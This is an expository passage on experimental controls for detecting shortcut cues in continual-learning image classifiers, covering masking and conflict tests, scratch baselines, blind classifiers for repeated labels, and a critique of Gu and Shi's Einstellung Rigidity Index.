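If the experimenters added the cue themselves, they can avoid both problems by testing on the original photographs. Natural cues have no such originals, so Gu and Shi suggest applying the same mask to categories without the cue, masking random places of equal area, and varying the mask's colour or filling the gap with plausible content. Suppose the mask lowers accuracy by 12 points on categories with the cue and by 4 points on the others. About 8 points are then due to the cue, if the mask otherwise harms both groups equally. It might not if, for example, fish often extend into the masked corner and flowers rarely do.

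Masking the cue can also bias a comparison between a pretrained network and one trained from scratch. The pretrained network may be less affected by any odd patch because it was trained on more varied images. The scratch baseline would then lose more accuracy under the mask and look more dependent on the cue than it is.

In a conflict test, such as the one Park and colleagues used, the cue points to the wrong category. Only the pairing of cue and category is new, so unfamiliar masks are less of a problem. The test also shows which wrong categories a network chooses. Suppose two networks each classify 30% of the conflict images correctly, out of ten categories. One assigns 65% of the images to the cue's category, so it is following the cue. The other assigns only 10% to the cue's category and spreads the remaining 60% over the other eight, which suggests it has mostly failed to learn the task.

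However, a conflict test forces a choice between two signals. A network that has learned the core feature well will still get every conflict image wrong if the cue always has slightly more influence. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, probes trained with fully reliable textures were about three times as accurate with the texture removed as with a conflicting one. Using both tests gives a clearer picture:

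| Accuracy with the cue removed | Accuracy with a conflicting cue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The network relies mainly on the core feature |
| High | Low | It has learned the core feature but follows the cue when they disagree |
| Low | Low, and most answers match the cue | It relies on the cue and has learned little else |
| Low | Low, and the answers are scattered | It has learned little, or the altered images confuse it |
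| Low | High | The mask is doing the damage |

### Testing throughout training

A network's reliance on a cue can change during training, so a test of the finished network can lead to the wrong explanation for a fast start. In an invented example with four categories, two networks train on images that contain a cue, and the experimenter tests them on images with and without it.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
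|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with the cue | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Pretrained, without the cue | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Scratch, with the cue | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Scratch, without the cue | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The pretrained network started fast mainly because of something other than the cue, and came to depend on the cue later. When it first reached 0.60 accuracy, after one epoch, it still scored 0.52 without the cue, keeping 77% of its accuracy above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The scratch baseline kept only 8% when it passed 0.60. By epoch 16, both networks lost 46 points without the cue, so testing them only then would not reveal the earlier difference.

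By contrast, the two-feature model relies on the cue at first but stops using it after enough training, so a test at the end would not detect the shortcut behind its fast start.

Researchers therefore need to plot the masked or conflict curve beside the ordinary one, using the same checkpoints. Park and colleagues tested their networks after 0, 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 epochs of fine-tuning, so they could see most of the protection disappear within the first epoch. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, uses a speed measure based on the number of epochs to 90% accuracy and measures generalisation separately, as an average over the last ten epochs of one stage of training. That average can show whether a model generalised by then, but not whether it already did when it first passed 90%.

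### Training without the cue

Masking and conflict tests show what a network relies on. To test whether the cue is needed for a pretrained network's lead, researchers can train both networks on data without it. If the lead remains, something else is enough to produce it. The cue may still contribute when it is present, and the new training data may contain other cues.

Researchers can assign the cue at random instead of removing it. The images then look much as before, and the cue is familiar at test time, but it carries no information about the label. However, a random cue also weakens any reliance a network already has on it, as it did in Salman and colleagues' experiments. The network may therefore learn slowly at first because it has to unlearn this reliance, and this delay would not appear if the cue were absent.

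Randomising also changes what the network learns next. In an artificial task from Park and colleagues, a small network that started with random textures reached an accuracy of 0.812 on conflict images, compared with 0.056 for a network trained normally. Their accuracies on matched images were similar, at 0.877 and 0.894. A randomised condition is therefore a good test of whether a network can learn the task without the cue, but its result doesn't describe a network trained on the original data.

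### Matching the scale of the weights

A researcher can separate the effect of reusable features from that of well-scaled weights by adding a third network, as Raghu and colleagues did, with random weights that match the scale of the pretrained ones. Suppose that, without the cue, the network trained from scratch takes 20 epochs to reach the threshold, the scale-matched network takes 15 and the pretrained network takes 12. Scale then accounts for 5 of the 8 epochs saved, and the arrangement of the weights accounts for the other 3.

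This division depends on how well the researcher tuned each network's learning rate and on which statistics the new weights copy. The 3 epochs could come from correlations between weights, which Maennel and colleagues studied, rather than from object detectors. Many networks also store scaling factors for the values inside each layer. Copying them keeps part of the earlier training, but resetting them may leave the new weights at an unsuitable scale.

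If a network loses its lead when its weights are redrawn at the same scale, the lead depended on how the weights were arranged. That arrangement could include detectors for the cue as well as for core features, so the control is most useful when the researcher trains the scale-matched network both with and without the cue.

### The four-run design

To find out whether a cue enlarges the benefit of earlier training, a researcher needs at least four runs: a scratch and a pretrained network, each trained with and without the cue. The scratch runs are essential because the area under a learning curve mixes a model's own ability to learn with the gains from earlier experience. *NeuMoSync* (2026), a paper on continual learning, adds a scratch baseline for this reason.

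Suppose the four networks need these numbers of epochs to reach the threshold:

| | Cue absent in training | Cue present in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 20 | 8 |
| Pretrained | 12 | 3 |
| Epochs saved by earlier training | 8 | 5 |
| Speed-up from earlier training | 1.67-fold | 2.67-fold |

When the cue is present, earlier training saves fewer epochs but speeds up learning by a larger factor. Both calculations are correct, so whether the cue seems to reduce or increase the benefit of earlier training depends on which one is used.

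The pretrained network would reach the threshold after 8 − 8 = 0 epochs if the cue had no effect on the number of epochs saved, and after 8 × 12/20 = 4.8 epochs if the cue had no effect on the speed-up. Any result between 0 and 4.8 epochs produces the same disagreement. A cue that makes a task very easy will often produce it, because few epochs are left to save.

Whether the difference or the ratio is the better scale depends on the question and on how earlier training speeds up learning. Someone paying for computation cares about the difference, because it gives the number of epochs saved. If earlier training replaces a fixed number of epochs, the difference should stay constant when the cue is added. If it makes every update more effective, as better-scaled weights might, the ratio should stay constant. Researchers rarely know in advance which is true, so they need to report all four times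 and choose the scale before they see the results.

The comparison is also noisier than any single run. Suppose each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 1 epoch. The difference between the two savings is −3 epochs, with a standard error of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The ratio between the two speed-ups is 1.6, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.3, calculated on a log scale. Neither result would be convincing. Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the pretrained network with the cue, because an error of 1 epoch is a third of its time, so that network needs more seeds and more frequent tests than the others.

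All four times also depend on the test images. If networks trained with the cue are also tested with it, 3 and 8 epochs are how long they take to reach the threshold by any means, including the shortcut. On images without the cue, they might need 14 and 30 epochs, or never reach it. Reporting both sets of times shows how much of the speed would carry over to deployment.

### Predictors that see only the cue

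Another control measures how well a model can predict from the suspected cue alone. The researcher trains a small model on just that cue, such as the corner of each image or the background without the animal. If this model cannot reach the threshold, the cue alone cannot explain how a network reached it.

In Gu and Shi's experiment, a network can't pass the 60% threshold using only the magenta square, and no training is needed to show this. Both marked categories have the same square, so a predictor that uses only the square can narrow an image down to those two categories but can't tell them apart. It gets 50% right on average. A network that passes 60% must therefore have learned something else as well. The square could still help it pass, because choosing between two categories is easier than choosing among four.

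If a cue-only predictor does well, a network could be using the cue, but only a masking or conflict test can establish that it is.

The simplest predictors see no input at all. One always gives the most common label, and another repeats the last one. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) uses two simple baselines to reveal unequal category sizes and repeated labels in data that arrive one example at a time. It also scores models by kappa instead of accuracy:

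κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the predictions would match the labels if someone shuffled the predictions. If 90% of the labels are the same, a predictor that always gives that label has an accuracy of 0.90 but a kappa of 0. But kappa doesn't correct for the order of the labels. If labels come in runs and no label is common overall, a predictor that repeats the previous label has a kappa almost as high as its accuracy.

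### High speed from repeated labels

*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used a predictor of this kind to show that a standard measure of adaptation speed was misleading. In online continual learning, images arrive in a stream. The network predicts the labels of the next few images, then receives the correct labels and trains on them. Researchers used online accuracy, the running average of the accuracy of these predictions, to measure how quickly a network adapts as the stream changes.

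The experiments used two large streams of photographs ordered by upload time. CGLM has 460,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, and CLOC has 39 million photographs from about 700 places. A blind classifier receives no images and predicts the most common label among the last few. On CGLM, it did best when it repeated the last label, scoring 50%, while random guessing would score 0.01%. On CLOC, it used the last ten labels and scored 17%.

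Repeating the last label can score well because photographs of the same place tend to arrive together. If runs of the same label average *L* images, this method is right for a fraction 1 − 1/*L* of the images. Runs averaging only two images are therefore enough for a score of 50%.

A network can exploit the order of the labels even when it isn't given the previous label as an input, because each update makes it more likely to predict the labels it has just trained on. Hammoud and colleagues built a method called OverAdapt to take advantage of this. It trains only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on Instagram photographs, and uses only the latest images. On CGLM, it beat the best existing method by more than 30 points. It could beat the blind classifier because it also used the images, and presumably only had to identify which of the recent landmarks each one showed.

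To measure retention, they tested each network at the end of the stream on a separate set of images from the whole period. The table shows the results on CGLM for OverAdapt and two variants.

| Images used for training | Layers trained | Online accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only (OverAdapt) | Last | 82% | 5% |
| Latest only | All | 78% | 7% |
| Random sample of all images so far | All | 34% | 42% |

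The variants that trained all layers started from ImageNet weights. One of them still scored 78%, so the Instagram features explain little of OverAdapt's success, which came mainly from training on only the latest images.

Low retention alone wouldn't prove that the online score was misleading, because a network could adapt well to the present and forget the past. Hammoud and colleagues therefore changed the test. Near-future accuracy skips the next *S* images and tests the network on the one after that:

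*a*ₜ = 1 if the network after step *t* correctly labels image *t* + 1 + *S*, and 0 otherwise

They chose the smallest *S* at which the blind classifier did about as badly as random guessing, which was 256 images on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. A larger shift would also have removed the label correlation, but the stream's content might have changed more by then.

On CGLM, methods that trained on only the latest images fell by about 70 points, while those that trained on a random sample of past images scored about the same as before, so the ranking reversed. The stable scores suggest that the stream's content changed little over 256 images and that losing the label correlation caused most of the fall. The ranking also reversed on CLOC. Hammoud and colleagues report a fall of 20–40% there, which cannot all be percentage points because the scores started at 24% and 27%. On CGLM, training on half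 recent and half random images gave about the same near-future accuracy as random sampling, but worse retention.

They then compared five methods that all used random sampling or stored every example. On CGLM, with a budget equivalent to ten updates per step, CosineFC did best, with a near-future accuracy of 38% and a retention of 77%. It was designed for ordinary continual learning instead of streams. With one update per step, ACM did best, at 29%. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) introduced ACM in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*. It keeps a pretrained network frozen and labels each image by looking up the most similar stored ones. ACM can learn from a single example, so its success shows that fast adaptation doesn't require forgetting.

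Whether repeated labels are a shortcut depends on the application. If a service receives photographs in the same bursts and learns each correct label immediately, the correlation still holds in deployment and using it is sensible. But people often need time to label images. Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) delayed the labels on CLOC in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*. Online accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with 100. Each step had 128 images, so the 100-step delay was 12,800 images, not far from the shift that made the blind classifier useless.

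Csaba and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in the stream, and mention Hammoud and colleagues' label correlations as a complementary argument. Running a blind classifier with the same delays would help separate the two explanations. Csaba and colleagues' paper is the later of the two and shares three authors with the earlier one, but it still uses online accuracy as its main measure.

Other researchers have adopted the correction only in part. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), a survey, includes near-future accuracy among the measures for online continual learning. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) lists five common measures, but not near-future accuracy. These use separate test data for each task, so repeated labels in the stream can't inflate them directly.

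*Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) reports accuracy both on the stream and on separate test images. On one dataset, raising a setting of the AFM method from 0.10 to 1.00 increased accuracy from 21.3% to 27.6% on the stream, but only from 22.9% to 24.0% on the test images. Label correlation could explain the difference, but checking this would require a blind classifier.

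### Shift designs

Psychologists can test whether faster learning depends on which feature an earlier task rewarded. An animal or a person first learns to choose between objects that vary in, say, colour and shape, where only colour predicts the reward. The experimenter then introduces objects with new colours and shapes. Colour still predicts the reward in an intradimensional shift, while shape predicts it in an extradimensional shift.

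All the objects are new, so remembered answers don't help after either kind of shift, and general practice at such problems should help equally after both. If learners reach the criterion sooner after an intradimensional shift than after an extradimensional one, they have probably learned to attend to colour. Rats, monkeys and people usually show this difference. A common version for rats uses pairs of bowls that differ in odour and filling material, with food buried in one bowl of each pair.

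The same design would work for networks. These invented figures are the numbers of updates to a threshold, in thousands:

| Earlier task depended on | New task depends on colour | New task depends on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 40 | 100 |
| Shape | 60 | 70 |
| No earlier task | 50 | 90 |

Shape is harder to learn than colour even without an earlier task, so the first row alone, where the extradimensional shift takes 2.5 times as long as the intradimensional one, overstates the effect of changing dimension. Averaged over the first two rows, intradimensional shifts take 55 thousand updates and extradimensional ones take 80 thousand, a ratio of about 1.5. The scratch baselines in the last row show that earlier training on the same dimension shortens learning by 10 or 20 thousand updates, while earlier training on the other dimension lengthens it by 10 thousand.

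If a network learns faster when the new task depends on the same dimension as the earlier one, the earlier task changed which features the network picks up quickly, but those features may still be shortcuts. If colour predicts the labels in both training sets but not in deployment, the network that learns fastest is the one that adopts the shortcut soonest. The new colours must also differ enough from the old ones. Otherwise, a network that learned to choose red may choose orange because it resembles red, and the experiment would measure that learned response instead of sensitivity to colour.

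### Cues that nobody has identified

Most of these controls require researchers to suspect a particular shortcut. Researchers who have no particular shortcut in mind can instead look for the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Gu and Shi propose three methods for doing this but do not test them.

An occlusion map shows how much a network's answer changes as a small cover slides across the image. Suppose covering the fish lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.50, while covering the top-left corner lowers it to 0.40. The corner then stands out on the map and deserves a closer look. Gu and Shi suggest masking the most influential 2–5% of pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy. In a 32×32-pixel CIFAR-100 image, that is about 20 to 51 pixels, compared with 16 in their magenta square.

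Attribution-guided deletion scores how much each pixel contributes to a model's answer, for example by using gradients. The researcher averages these scores over many images of a category, then deletes the same high-scoring area from every test image. This suits a hospital's stamp that is always in the same corner of its X-rays. It would miss a stamp that moves around, because averaging spreads the stamp's scores over the whole image.

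Counterfactual replacement removes a broad class of possible cues at once, for instance by swapping the backgrounds of different animal photographs. The experimenter has to guess the kind of cue but not its exact form. Poorly blended edges around the animal can also lower accuracy, so a useful check is to replace each background with another from the same category.

False positives arise mainly because influential pixels may belong to the core feature. Deleting the outline of a fish should lower the accuracy of even a network that recognises fish properly. Comparison with randomly placed masks of equal size shows whether the selected pixels matter more than others, but not whether they are a cue. To establish that, someone has to judge whether the area belongs to the task, or test the network on images without the suspected pattern. Gu and Shi's control, which applies the masks to cue-free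 categories, is also hard to use here because nobody yet knows which categories are free of cues.

The choice of mask can bias a comparison between networks. If each network gets a mask based on its own map, the masks remove different things, and a mask based on one network's map will tend to hurt that network more. Testing both networks with both masks reveals this bias. Researchers also need to draw the maps from one set of images and measure accuracy on another, or the masks will partly reflect chance features of the images used to make them.

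These methods can miss real cues as well. If the same watermark appears in two corners, covering only one may change nothing. A faint colour cast over the whole image has no small area to cover. Testing on images from a different camera, hospital or website can reveal such cues without anyone locating them, because accidental patterns in one source are less likely to hold in another. If the pretrained network keeps its lead on those images throughout training, a cue specific to the first source is unlikely to explain the lead. If the lead disappears, the network may have relied on such a cue, or the new images may be harder or show different kinds of objects.

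## What does the Einstellung Rigidity Index measure, and what did its experiment find?

Gu and Shi's Einstellung Rigidity Index tests whether a continual learner learns quickly because of a suspected cue. It combines a baseline trained from scratch with a masking test and produces three numbers. Gu and Shi propose it as a first screen, to be followed by closer tests if the numbers look suspicious. They tried it on one image task, where earlier training made most of the networks learn faster, but the cue seems to have hindered them. However, parts of the paper contradict its table, and some features of the design make the result hard to interpret.

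### Three numbers and two patterns

Each number compares a continual learner (CL), which learned other tasks first, with the scratch baseline (S). The first is the adaptation delay, the difference between the two networks' times to a threshold τ in effective epochs:

*AD* = *T*_CL(τ) − *T*_S(τ)

The second is the performance deficit, the difference between the final accuracies:

*PD* = *A*_S − *A*_CL

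A positive deficit means that the continual learner ended up worse. Both numbers use test images that contain the cue.

The third number requires a second test with the cue masked. For each network, let

Δ = accuracy with the cue − accuracy with the cue masked

Gu and Shi's "relative suboptimal feature reliance", or relative cue reliance for short, is

*SFR*_rel = Δ_CL − Δ_S

Suppose a continual learner reaches the threshold after 6 epochs and the scratch baseline reaches it after 14. Their final scores are 0.80 and 0.78 with the cue, and 0.50 and 0.66 without it. The delay is 6 − 14 = −8 epochs, the deficit is 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02, and the relative reliance is (0.80 − 0.50) − (0.78 − 0.66) = +0.18. The continual learner learns faster and scores slightly higher with the cue, but its score falls much more when the cue is removed.

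That is Gu and Shi's warning pattern. They contrast it with a benign one.

| | Adaptation delay | Performance deficit | Relative cue reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning pattern | Far below 0 | 0 or less | Above 0 |
| Benign pattern | Below 0 | Above 0 | Below 0 |

The benign pattern has a positive deficit because a network that ignores a helpful cue may score slightly lower while the cue is present.

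The third number is harder to interpret when the cue lowers accuracy. Masking the cue then raises accuracy, so Δ is negative. Suppose Δ is −0.02 for the continual learner and −0.10 for the scratch baseline. The relative reliance is +0.08, which would normally suggest a shortcut, but here it means that the cue hurts the continual learner less. Gu and Shi therefore reverse the interpretation when Δ is negative, so that a positive value means less harm and a negative value means more. They also offer a variant based on magnitudes, for which the natural formula is |Δ_CL| − |Δ_S|. It gives −0.08 in this example, so the cue affects the continual learner less. The rule does not cover a cue that harms one network and helps the other, as happens in their table.

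### Eight categories, then four

CIFAR-100 has 20 broad categories, each containing five narrow ones. Each narrow category has 500 training images and 100 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). "Fish", for example, covers aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout, so a network has to give a ray and a trout the same label.

If Gu and Shi used all the images, they trained on 20,000 images from eight broad categories in the first phase and 10,000 from four in the second. The test on the two categories with the magenta square had 1,000 images.

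Two of the five methods in the experiment restrict how the weights change. Online EWC adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) removes the part of each update that would most disturb the network's responses to old inputs.

DER++ stores old images together with the scores that the network gave them at the time. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, define its loss as

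loss on new images + α × average of ‖*z* − *h*(*x*)‖² + β × average loss on stored images with their true labels

where *z* is the list of stored scores for image *x* and *h*(*x*) is the list of scores the network gives it now. The middle term makes the network reproduce its earlier answers in full, including how similar it found the wrong categories. Buzzega and colleagues report that setting both α and β to 0.5 works reliably.

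Gu and Shi set the threshold at 0.6, smoothed accuracy over three points, and trained for 50 effective epochs with four seeds.

### Better without the square

The table shows the final accuracies of the scratch baseline and three of the continual learners.

| | Marked categories, square visible | Marked categories, square masked | Unmarked categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch baseline | 0.628 | 0.608 | 0.706 |
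| Plain fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.793 |
| Online EWC | 0.606 | 0.691 | 0.804 |
| GPM | 0.602 | 0.694 | 0.792 |

Plain fine-tuning has a deficit of 0.628 − 0.600 = 0.028. Its Δ is 0.600 − 0.695 = −0.095 and the scratch baseline's is 0.628 − 0.608 = +0.020, so its relative reliance is −0.115. It reached the 0.6 threshold 15 effective epochs before the scratch baseline. Online EWC and GPM were also faster than the scratch baseline, with deficits of 0.022 and 0.026 and relative reliances of −0.105 and −0.112.

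All three fit the benign pattern, so Gu and Shi interpret the result as faster learning without shortcut use. A network that depended on the square should do worse when the square is covered, and these networks did much better. Gu and Shi suggest that the networks learned features related to the objects in the first phase, and that these features, together with the constraints against forgetting, made them less likely to use the square, which then acted as a distractor. The scratch baseline had no such features and used the square slightly.

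The role they give to the constraints is doubtful, because plain fine-tuning has no constraints and produces almost the same results. The earlier training alone is enough to explain this part of the result.

The unmarked categories, where Gu and Shi also mention a benefit from earlier training, provide stronger evidence of that benefit than the index does. Plain fine-tuning beats the scratch baseline by 0.087 on these categories (0.793 − 0.706) and by the same amount on the marked categories with the square masked (0.695 − 0.608). GPM leads by 0.086 in both cases, and online EWC by 0.098 and 0.083. Earlier training therefore seems to have added eight to ten points when the square was not visible. The experiment had no scale-matched or similar baseline, so it cannot show whether the gain came from object features or from something simpler, such as a match between the weights and the statistics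 of photographs.

The small deficits are much less certain than the gain from masking. Gu and Shi report deficits of 0.028 ± 0.020 for plain fine-tuning, 0.022 ± 0.046 for online EWC and 0.026 ± 0.026 for GPM. If the ± figures are standard deviations over four seeds, the standard errors are half as large. The deficits are then 2.8, 1.0 and 2.0 standard errors from zero, and the relative reliances are at least six. With only four runs, the usual 5% test requires about 3.2. If the ± figures are already standard errors, the deficits are half as many standard errors from zero, and the relative reliances are three to four. All three comparisons also use the same scratch baseline, so a few lucky scratch runs would make all the deficits positive at once.

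### Why did deep generative replay fail?

Deep Generative Replay was the only method that did not learn quickly. Its accuracy on the marked categories ended at 0.381, a deficit of 0.247. It never reached the 0.6 threshold, so its adaptation delay there is censored. Gu and Shi attribute the failure to generated images of the old categories that were too general and kept the network from finding features specific to the new ones.

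That does not seem to be the whole explanation. It would have made all four new categories difficult, but the network scored 0.730 on the unmarked ones, above the scratch baseline's 0.706. Either something about the marked images caused the difficulty, or the network tended to choose unmarked categories, which would raise its score on those and lower its score on the marked ones. A table showing which wrong categories it chose would help distinguish these two possibilities.

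This network also received the highest composite score, a single number that Gu and Shi calculate from the three parts. But it shows none of the three warning signs, since it did not reach the threshold early, its deficit is positive, and its relative reliance is negative. A high composite score can therefore mean that a network failed to learn, not that it learned a shortcut, so the three parts are more useful when kept separate.

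### Passages that contradict the table

One paragraph in the paper's results section contradicts the table. It gives the continual learners a deficit of about −0.11, meaning that they were more accurate than the scratch baseline on marked images, and a small positive relative reliance. In the table, the deficits are small and positive, and the relative reliances are about −0.11.

Swapping the table's two columns gives exactly the values in that paragraph, so the columns were plausibly mixed up. The table is more trustworthy because its deficits and relative reliances follow from its accuracies, as the calculation for plain fine-tuning shows, and because the abstract and discussion match it.

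A second contradiction concerns the scratch baseline. According to the caption of a plot of relative reliance over time, Δ was negative for every model, meaning that masking helped them all. But in the table, masking lowers the scratch baseline's accuracy from 0.628 to 0.608. The rule for harmful cues would apply directly if the caption were right. By the table's figures, however, the relative reliance of −0.115 combines 9.5 points of harm from the cue in one network with 2 points of benefit in the scratch baseline.

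Gu and Shi also describe the result in ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage they call the continual learners "more rigid" with respect to the square, apparently meaning that it affected them less. In the discussion they write that the results do not indicate rigidity, and in the conclusion they mention greater sensitivity to the square. The last two statements can both be right, because a network can be sensitive to the square without using it to choose the right answer. According to the table, the square affected the fine-tuned network more than the scratch baseline but did not help it.

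A chart of adaptation delays at seven thresholds has two smaller discrepancies. According to its legend, 15 of the 35 combinations of method and threshold had no crossing, but the chart gives a delay for all but four. The 15 may include combinations in which only some of the runs crossed. The delays also all end in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of three whole numbers would, while averages of four would sometimes end in .5. The delays may therefore be averages over three seeds instead of four.

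None of this changes the four accuracies behind the main comparison, but a reader who relies on the wrong paragraph will get the wrong sign for two of the three parts.

### A threshold at the end of the curve

The criticisms from here on are based on the published figures and design and are not Gu and Shi's findings. The threshold of 0.6 is almost exactly where the continual learners finished. Plain fine-tuning averaged 0.600 at the end, GPM 0.602 and online EWC 0.606. The scratch baseline finished only slightly higher, at 0.628. When a threshold is this close to a plateau, noise can move the crossing by many epochs.

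Gu and Shi's chart shows how much the choice matters. A negative number means the continual learner was faster, measured in effective epochs.

| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | −3.0 | −4.7 | −7.0 | −8.0 | −10.3 | −15.0 | −16.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.0 | −4.7 | −6.7 | −7.0 | −7.7 | −9.0 | −15.0 |
| Online EWC | −3.0 | −4.3 | −6.3 | −7.0 | −7.7 | −10.0 | −13.0 |
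| GPM | −3.0 | −4.7 | −7.0 | −7.7 | −9.7 | −12.7 | −3.0 |
| Deep Generative Replay | −1.3 | 1.3 | 20.7 | – | – | – | – |

The first four methods were faster than the scratch baseline at every threshold, but the size of their lead depends on the threshold. At 0.45, their delays are within one epoch of each other, while at 0.60 they range from −3.0 to −16.3 epochs. Between 0.55 and 0.60, GPM's lead shrinks by almost ten epochs and plain fine-tuning's grows by six. Differences in the methods' ranking by delay at 0.60 would therefore mostly reflect noise.

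A network can reach 50% on the marked categories using the square alone, so the square could explain a crossing at any threshold up to 0.50. Crossing 0.55 or 0.60 requires something more, but the delays at those thresholds are less stable. Measuring the adaptation delay on masked images as well would avoid this conflict. The continual learners finished at about 0.69 on masked images and the scratch baseline at 0.608, so a threshold of 0.50 or 0.55 would be below both final levels, and a network that uses only the square could not reach it.

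### What counts as chance?

Gu and Shi give the chance level on the marked categories as 50%. Deep Generative Replay's score of 38.1%, almost twelve points lower, doesn't fit this. On 1,000 test images, a network guessing between two categories would score within about three points of 50% in 95% of runs. To score as low as 38.1% with only two possible answers, a network would have to be systematically wrong.

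The score expected from random guessing depends on how many answers the network can choose from. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of test. In task-incremental learning, the network knows which task an image belongs to and chooses only among that task's categories, so with four new categories guessing would score 25%. In class-incremental learning, it chooses among all the categories it has learned, so with twelve categories guessing would score 8.3%. The 50% figure is the score of the cue-only rule, not of random guessing.

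The distinction also affects the comparison with the scratch baseline, which learned only four categories. If the continual learners had to choose among twelve answers and the baseline among four, the continual learners took a harder test, which alone might produce a small performance deficit.

The experiment probably wasn't a class-incremental test, because plain fine-tuning apparently still scored 0.684 on the first eight categories after the new training. In such tests, plain fine-tuning normally loses nearly everything it learned earlier. When Buzzega and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 two categories at a time, plain fine-tuning ended at 19.6% over all ten, about what a network would score by getting the last two categories right and the other eight wrong. When they told the network which pair to choose from, it scored 61.0%, compared with 98.3% for a network trained on everything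 together. Guessing would give 50%. The network therefore forgot a lot over five tasks even on this easier test, although it might forget less over only two.

Gu and Shi's continual learners also have suspiciously similar scores on the old categories. Online EWC scored 0.691, GPM 0.678 and Deep Generative Replay 0.682, so methods designed to prevent forgetting did no better than a method that does nothing about it. Gu and Shi may have measured these scores at the end of the first phase, before the new training could cause any forgetting, which would explain the similarity. If so, the scores are not evidence of the "strong retention" that Gu and Shi describe. They also couldn't support the explanation of Deep Generative Replay's failure, which assumes the network kept its old skills while it struggled with new ones.

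Van de Ven and colleagues describe a common trade-off in which methods that forget less also learn new things less well. The experiment doesn't show this trade-off, since online EWC and GPM match plain fine-tuning on both the old categories and the unmarked new ones. Either the constraints were too weak to matter, or the scores come from different moments in training. In both cases, the experiment provides little evidence about how the continual learning methods differ in rigidity.

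### A cue that nobody used much

Although the square cannot separate the two marked categories, it could have helped a great deal by ruling out the other two. Suppose the scratch baseline's errors on masked images are spread evenly, so that it gives the right answer 60.8% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 13.1% of the time. If it then used the square to exclude the two unmarked categories, its accuracy would rise to

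0.608 / (0.608 + 0.131) = 0.82

The actual figure with the square visible was 0.628. If most of the errors were confusions between the two marked categories, that would account for some of the gap, because the square would not help tell them apart. But it cannot explain why the continual learners lost more than eight points when the square appeared.

That loss is puzzling, given what other experiments have found about conspicuous, reliable cues. The networks had trained with the square visible, so the masked test images were the unfamiliar ones, yet the continual learners behaved as if the images with the square were unfamiliar. Gu and Shi's explanation is that semantic features from the first phase made the square a distractor. That explains why a network would ignore the square, but it doesn't obviously explain why the square would still disrupt a network that had trained on it for 50 epochs.

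The first step would be to check the training code to confirm that the square appeared in the continual learners' second-phase images at the same position and brightness as in the test. It would also help to train new copies of the networks without the square and then test them with it. If those networks also lose about nine points, the square is disrupting the networks as a foreign object would, and the second phase did little to reduce that effect.

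### Learners that fit neither pattern

Even with a better cue, the two patterns would leave out some important cases. Perhaps the best outcome of earlier training is a network that learns faster, ends up more accurate and does not use the cue. Suppose such a continual learner scores 0.80 with and without the cue, while the scratch baseline scores 0.70 with it and 0.62 without. The deficit is −0.10 and the relative reliance is −0.08. The benign pattern requires a positive deficit, so it excludes this network, even though the network is better than the scratch baseline on all three counts.

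The warning pattern can also appear when a network has learned the task well. Suppose the continual learner falls from 0.90 to 0.80 when the cue is removed, and the scratch baseline falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The deficit is −0.30 and the relative reliance is +0.05, so if the continual learner also learned faster, it would match the warning pattern. Yet it still scores 25 points higher than the baseline without the cue, and its drop was larger partly because it started from a higher score.

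In a third case, the index gives no warning because it compares two networks and cannot detect a weakness they share. If both networks score 0.95 with the cue and 0.30 without it, the relative reliance is zero, although both depend on the cue almost completely.

A simple addition handles the first two cases. From the definitions, the performance deficit on masked images is

(*A*_S − Δ_S) − (*A*_CL − Δ_CL) = *PD* + *SFR*_rel

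so the sum of the index's last two parts shows which network is more accurate when the cue is gone. The sum is −0.18 for the network that does not use the cue and −0.25 for the one that matches the warning pattern, and both are clearly ahead of their baselines. In the very first example, it is −0.02 + 0.18 = +0.16, which is a good reason for concern. For plain fine-tuning in Gu and Shi's experiment, it is 0.028 − 0.115 = −0.087. The third case still requires someone to look at the masked accuracies themselves.

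### What the index still adds

The calculation for plain fine-tuning is also the best argument for the index. On ordinary test images, the continual learners looked quick to learn but slightly less accurate than the scratch baseline, and someone who saw only those curves might have concluded that earlier training saved time but slightly reduced accuracy. The masking test showed an advantage of nearly nine points that didn't appear in the ordinary test. Few studies of continual learning report speed, final accuracy and reliance on a cue for the same networks against the same baseline. Reporting all three made it possible to find this advantage and to check the paper's claims.

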